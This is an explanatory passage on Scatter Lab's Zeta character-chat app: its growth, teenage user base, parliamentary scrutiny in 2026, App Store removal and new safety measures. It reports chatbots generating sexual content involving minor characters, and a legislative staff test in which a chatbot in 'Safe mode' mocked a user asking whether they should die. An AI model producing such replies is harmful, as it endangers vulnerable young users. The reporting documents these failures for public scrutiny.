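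### Investors after the withdrawal

In 2023, SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, invested 15 billion won in Scatter Lab, the clearest sign that investors still had confidence in Kim. This was a third of all the money Scatter Lab says it has raised, and more than eleven times the size of the 2015 round. SK Telecom knew about the penalty and the lawsuit, and evidently thought the company was worth the risk.

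It is harder to tell what investors thought in 2021 and 2022, while Scatter Lab was rebuilding Luda. The company also lists Krafton, the games company behind PUBG, among its backers, but gives no date or amount, so Krafton could have invested before or after the scandal.

SK Telecom had launched its own AI assistant, A., in 2022, and may also have wanted Scatter Lab's skill in making chatbots that people talked to for pleasure, as well as a share in Luda. By November 2023, Scatter Lab was also trying to sell that skill to other businesses through a product called PingPong Studio.

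## Zeta and Kim's present role

On Zeta (제타), which Scatter Lab opened in April 2024, users play with characters that they or other users have invented, whereas the company itself wrote Lee Luda's personality. Zeta made Scatter Lab profitable within a year. By late 2026, it had also led to two parliamentary summonses for Kim in one autumn and a review by South Korea's content regulator, and new users could no longer find the app in Apple's App Store.

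### How users create a story

A story on Zeta is called a "plot". Its creator decides on a character, a world and a situation, and the AI then plays the character and continues the story as the user types. For example, the character might be a lighthouse keeper on an island where ships keep disappearing. A user might question the keeper, row out to a wreck or accuse him of sinking the ships, and the AI has to respond. Because the creator writes only the starting point, checking a plot in advance doesn't show what will happen in a conversation.

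Zeta was mostly text until 23 September 2026, when Scatter Lab released a "visual novel mode". *스캐터랩 '제타', AI 캐릭터 대화 따라 표정·배경 바뀐다* (이, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, describes how it works. The character's expression and the background change with the story, and players can choose from set options or roll dice. If a new person enters the scene, the AI draws them. Creators who supply a description and reference pictures get images of the character, a range of expressions, backgrounds and an introduction.

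Zeta earns money from in-app payments and subscriptions. Creators can also earn money by designing outfits for characters and selling them to other users. In July 2026 Scatter Lab and the film company Barunson E&A opened a contest with 100 million won in prizes for creators in South Korea and Japan. The judges included Maggie Kang, a director of *KPop Demon Hunters*, according to 이 (2026), in *[ZD SW 투데이] 총상금 1억 '제타 글로벌 크리에이터 콘테스트' 개최 外*.

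### From companion to entertainment

In a job advertisement from about early 2025, Scatter Lab described Zeta as a replacement for webtoons (online comics) and web novels, one that makes the user the main character instead of the reader of an author's work. It told applicants that Zeta was not an AI character-chat app. The market for webtoons and web novels was much larger than the market for a single virtual friend.

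The Luda affair probably influenced the change as well. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) quotes the company's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young: "We could not afford another mistake." Ha said the company had built new anonymisation processes, brought in outside experts and "redefined the product".

Zeta also had a practical advantage because its users constantly supply new characters, whereas Scatter Lab had to develop its earlier chatbots itself. Zeta passed Luda's total number of users within a year.

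Kim's public language changed with the product. In 2021 he told 채 that AI could help people who had nobody to accept and encourage them. In September 2026 he called the visual novel mode "an important turning point" and promised new ways for users to create their own stories with AI. The next month he described Zeta as "a new form of entertainment in which the user becomes the protagonist", according to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*. Both 2026 remarks came with company announcements, so they are better evidence of how Kim wants people to see Zeta than of what he privately thinks it does for them.

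Other people still describe Zeta much as Kim once described Luda. 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"…김종철 "법 개정·보완 노력*, describe it as a service designed for forming emotional relationships with AI characters, by talking to them as friends or lovers. If Zeta is a kind of comic, the main concern is whether its content suits the reader's age, but if it is a companion, a teenager could come to depend on it even if every message were harmless.

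### Users, sales and funding

Zeta's audience has been young from the start. In October 2024, 87 per cent of users were in their teens and twenties, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users*, and average use was 130 minutes a day. The published figures for its size measure different things:

| Date | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 1 million users since launch | Asia Business Daily |
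| January 2025 | 1.6 million sign-ups, 500,000 weekly users and 300,000 daily users | Scatter Lab |
| First half of 2026 | 1.29 million monthly users on average | 이, citing Mobile Index |
| September 2026 | More than 13 million sign-ups worldwide | 이 |
| October 2026 | 110 million hours of use in a month | 안 and 서, quoting the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee |

The sign-ups include users abroad and people who tried Zeta once and left. The monthly figure comes from a ranking of the South Korean market, so it probably covers only users there.

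Lee Ju-hee said Zeta's 110 million hours of use were more than twice ChatGPT's total. If those hours also refer to South Korea, they come to about 85 hours a month for each of the 1.29 million users, or nearly three hours a day. This is a rough estimate, since the two figures may come from different data firms and different months, but use is clearly heavy. In early 2025 Scatter Lab told job applicants that users spent more than 12 hours a week on the app. *Gen Z picks Zeta* (Jie, 2025) reported that in November 2025 the analytics firm Wiseapp ranked Zeta above ChatGPT as South Korea's most-used AI chatbot. "Most-used" probably refers to time spent rather than the number of users.

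Zeta made Scatter Lab profitable seven months after the launch, according to Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025). By July 2025 the company had been in profit for three quarters in a row. In the latest quarter it made an operating profit of nearly 900 million won on sales of about 5.2 billion won, a margin of 17 per cent. Sales had grown by about 20 per cent a month since the launch.

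Zeta also gave Kim the Japanese business he had wanted since Text At. In January 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that monthly sales in Japan had passed 1.1 billion won. At that rate, quarterly sales in Japan would be more than 60 per cent of what the whole company earned in a quarter in mid-2025. Zeta also operates in the United States.

The job advertisement gives Scatter Lab's total funding as 41 billion won. This is probably the 34 million dollars on the company's English page, converted at about 1,200 won to the dollar, since both sources name the same investors. SK Telecom invested in 2023, before Zeta launched, and neither source lists a new investor from 2024. Zeta therefore seems to have grown on earlier investment and then on its own sales. The 41 billion won total dates from early 2025, so Scatter Lab may have raised more since.

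### The concerns about teenagers

About half of Zeta's users are teenagers, according to the Newspim report *'10대 이용자 절반' 제타 국감 증인 출석…AI 스타트업 업계도 촉각* (이, 2026). In April 2025, when Zeta was open to anyone aged 14 or over, a reporter tried it for Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*. The reporter found it as absorbing as a fantasy, but encountered rampant swearing and vulgar language, and provocative topics that made it hard to call the service healthy or safe. Scatter Lab already had a "three-strikes" policy and a keyword filter by then, though Luda had shown in 2021 that keyword filters can miss a lot.

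A more serious complaint followed in October 2026, when Zeta was criticised for generating sexual conversations involving characters who were minors (이데일리, *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진*, 2026). Later that month the content regulator, the Broadcasting, Media and Communications Standards Commission (방송미디어통신심의위원회), announced that it had found sexualised characters and descriptions of sexual acts on AI chat services. 박 (2026) reported in *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의* that the regulator would investigate how the companies kept such material from minors and begin formal reviews in November. The regulator's findings concerned the industry as a whole, so they do not show how common this material was on Zeta.

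The evidence on emotional dependence is also mostly about chatbots in general. *친구처럼 다가온 'AI 캐릭터챗'…청소년 지킬 '보호자'는 어디에* (김, 2026) described teenagers turning to AI characters for emotional support. In a survey covered by *AI 챗봇에 빠진 청소년들…한국은 안전장치 '부재'* (이, 2026), three in four South Korean teenagers had acted on a chatbot's answer or seriously considered doing so, though many of those answers may have been about homework or what to eat. The worry applies to Zeta in particular because of how much time its young users spend there.

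### Three summonses and no testimony

The National Assembly's science and communications committee first called Kim as a witness in 2025, over sexual and violent conversations that teenagers might see on Zeta. The audit session broke down before anyone could question him. The committee called him again for 12 October 2026, this time about the risks of AI chatbots, and the education committee called him for 23 October. The 23 October hearing clashed with his trip to a forum in Japan, according to 이. A company representative said the trip was already planned and Kim could not avoid missing the hearing.

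At the October hearing, lawmakers questioned Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the government's Broadcasting, Media and Communications Commission. Lee Ju-hee, of the Democratic Party, said that nearly nine in ten Zeta users were in their teens or twenties and that neither parents nor teachers could control private chats with an AI. She cited a survey by the children's charity ChildFund Korea (초록우산), in which 52 per cent of teenagers who had asked chatbots about self-harm, violence or sexual matters had received specific answers. She wanted the law to require age checks, a guardian's consent, time limits and a procedure for dangerous conversations. The chairman agreed in principle and promised to work with other ministries on changes to the law.

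Staff of Kim Sun-min, of the Rebuilding Korea Party, had tested the existing protections on character-chat services including Zeta and its competitor Crack, using accounts without adult verification and with "Safe mode" switched on. When the user asked whether they should die, the AI mocked them, and the story later turned to a death and a memorial. 안 and 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'*, do not say which service produced the reply, so it may not have come from Zeta. The test still raised a question for Kim Jong-yoon, because Zeta relies on a mode of the same name to protect minors.

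She also criticised the authorities. Of 119 complaints about character-chat services, 76 were still under review, and some had been waiting for 494 days. The chairman of KISO's new-technology committee, on which Scatter Lab had sat, promised to put her requests for clearer guidelines to the organisation's policy committee.

Kim's absence left the lawmakers without answers that only the company could give, such as how often Safe mode fails. He responded that month with a new policy and a short statement.

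### Kim's answer: limits and adult verification

Scatter Lab plans to limit minors to three hours a day and 100,000 won (roughly 70 dollars) a month by default, starting in South Korea before the end of 2026. Zeta will suggest a break as users approach the time limit and stop them from continuing once they reach it. One report dates the announcement to 12 October, the day of the first hearing, although 이데일리 reported the plan a day earlier. Wrtn Technologies, which owns Crack, announced the same two limits in September and will let minors exceed them with a guardian's consent.

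Zeta already had several other protections. Users start in Safe mode, which restricts content considered harmful to minors, and only verified adults can switch to the freer "Unlimit mode". If a user repeatedly mentions suicide or self-harm, Zeta directs them to a professional counselling service. The screen always shows that the user is talking to an AI. Kim said it was important for teenagers to enjoy Zeta "safely and healthily" and promised to improve the protections and take part in discussions with the government.

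The new limits are fairly generous. In early 2025, Scatter Lab put average use at twelve hours a week, or about an hour and 43 minutes a day, so a typical teenager could carry on as before. The spending limit is also far above the average. Even if the 500,000 weekly users of January 2025 alone had paid for all of the company's mid-2025 sales, they would have spent about 3,500 won each per month. Both limits are therefore aimed at the heaviest users. That may be sensible, since those users are probably at the greatest risk, but the limits won't do much about what everyone else sees in their first hour.

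The limits also work only if minors are identified correctly. The content regulator has asked companies to verify ages, for example through mobile phones, instead of letting users type in an age. If Zeta checks only those who want Unlimit mode, a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 could use Safe mode without a time limit.

### Apple and the content regulator

On 7 November 2026 Scatter Lab announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from the App Store. Existing users could keep using the app, make payments and renew subscriptions, and anyone who had downloaded it before could reinstall it. New iPhone users had to use the website. The company confirmed that Zeta was no longer in the store and said it was in talks with Apple.

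Three foreign character-chat apps, PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai, had disappeared from the store in October, around the time Apple tightened its rules. On 16 October Apple clarified that developers must prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented. In early November it announced a minimum age rating of 18 for apps in which a virtual companion exchanges romantic or sexual content with the user. The requirement took effect on 16 November, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to declare whether it applies to them.

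The timing suggests a connection, but Wrtn's character-chat apps stayed in the store, so Apple had not removed the whole category. Scatter Lab believed the removal had to do with user-protection standards abroad and said Apple had not given it a specific reason, according to 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*. Even if Zeta returns, the new 18+ rating would put the iPhone app off limits to most of its teenage users. Wrtn was already preparing to raise Crack's rating from 15 to 18.

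The South Korean review is separate and could have wider effects, because it isn't limited to iPhones. In October the content regulator met 15 AI chat companies, shared examples of what it had found and asked them to separate adult content clearly from the rest. It then sent Scatter Lab, Wrtn and others formal notice that it might designate material on their services as harmful to minors, which would bar them from supplying that material to anyone underage. On 17 November it had not yet decided whether to designate anything. It was still collecting the companies' comments and planned to consider the cases together afterward.

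### Park Se-woong and the safety team

That same day, Scatter Lab announced a Trust & Safety team that reports directly to the chief executive. 이데일리 reported that Kim leads it himself. The team combines safety policy, technology and daily operations, and half of the company's main AI developers will work on models that check content and conversations. The company did not give a headcount, so the team's size is unclear, and some of those developers may not formally belong to it.

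The team will check each plot when the creator makes it, when it is released and when Zeta shows it to users. AI models will examine the text and pictures and give the plot an age rating. A separate model will try to prevent unsuitable replies during conversations, using standards that depend on the user's age. Staff will also review regular samples and user reports, and use what they find to improve the rules and the models. In the lighthouse story, the first checks could catch an indecent picture of the keeper, but only the conversation model could catch an indecent scene that begins an hour into the game. Checking conversations is harder, and most of that work was still only planned in November.

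Kim and Park Se-woong (박세웅) are co-CEOs under the Korean arrangement called 각자대표, which allows each of them to represent the company alone. The arrangement does not itself determine how they divide the work, and that division is unclear. 안 and 서 named both as chief executives on 12 October 2026, so Park had the job by then, though the date of his appointment is uncertain. Kim was still presenting Zeta's new features in September 2026, and since November he has also been in charge of its safety.
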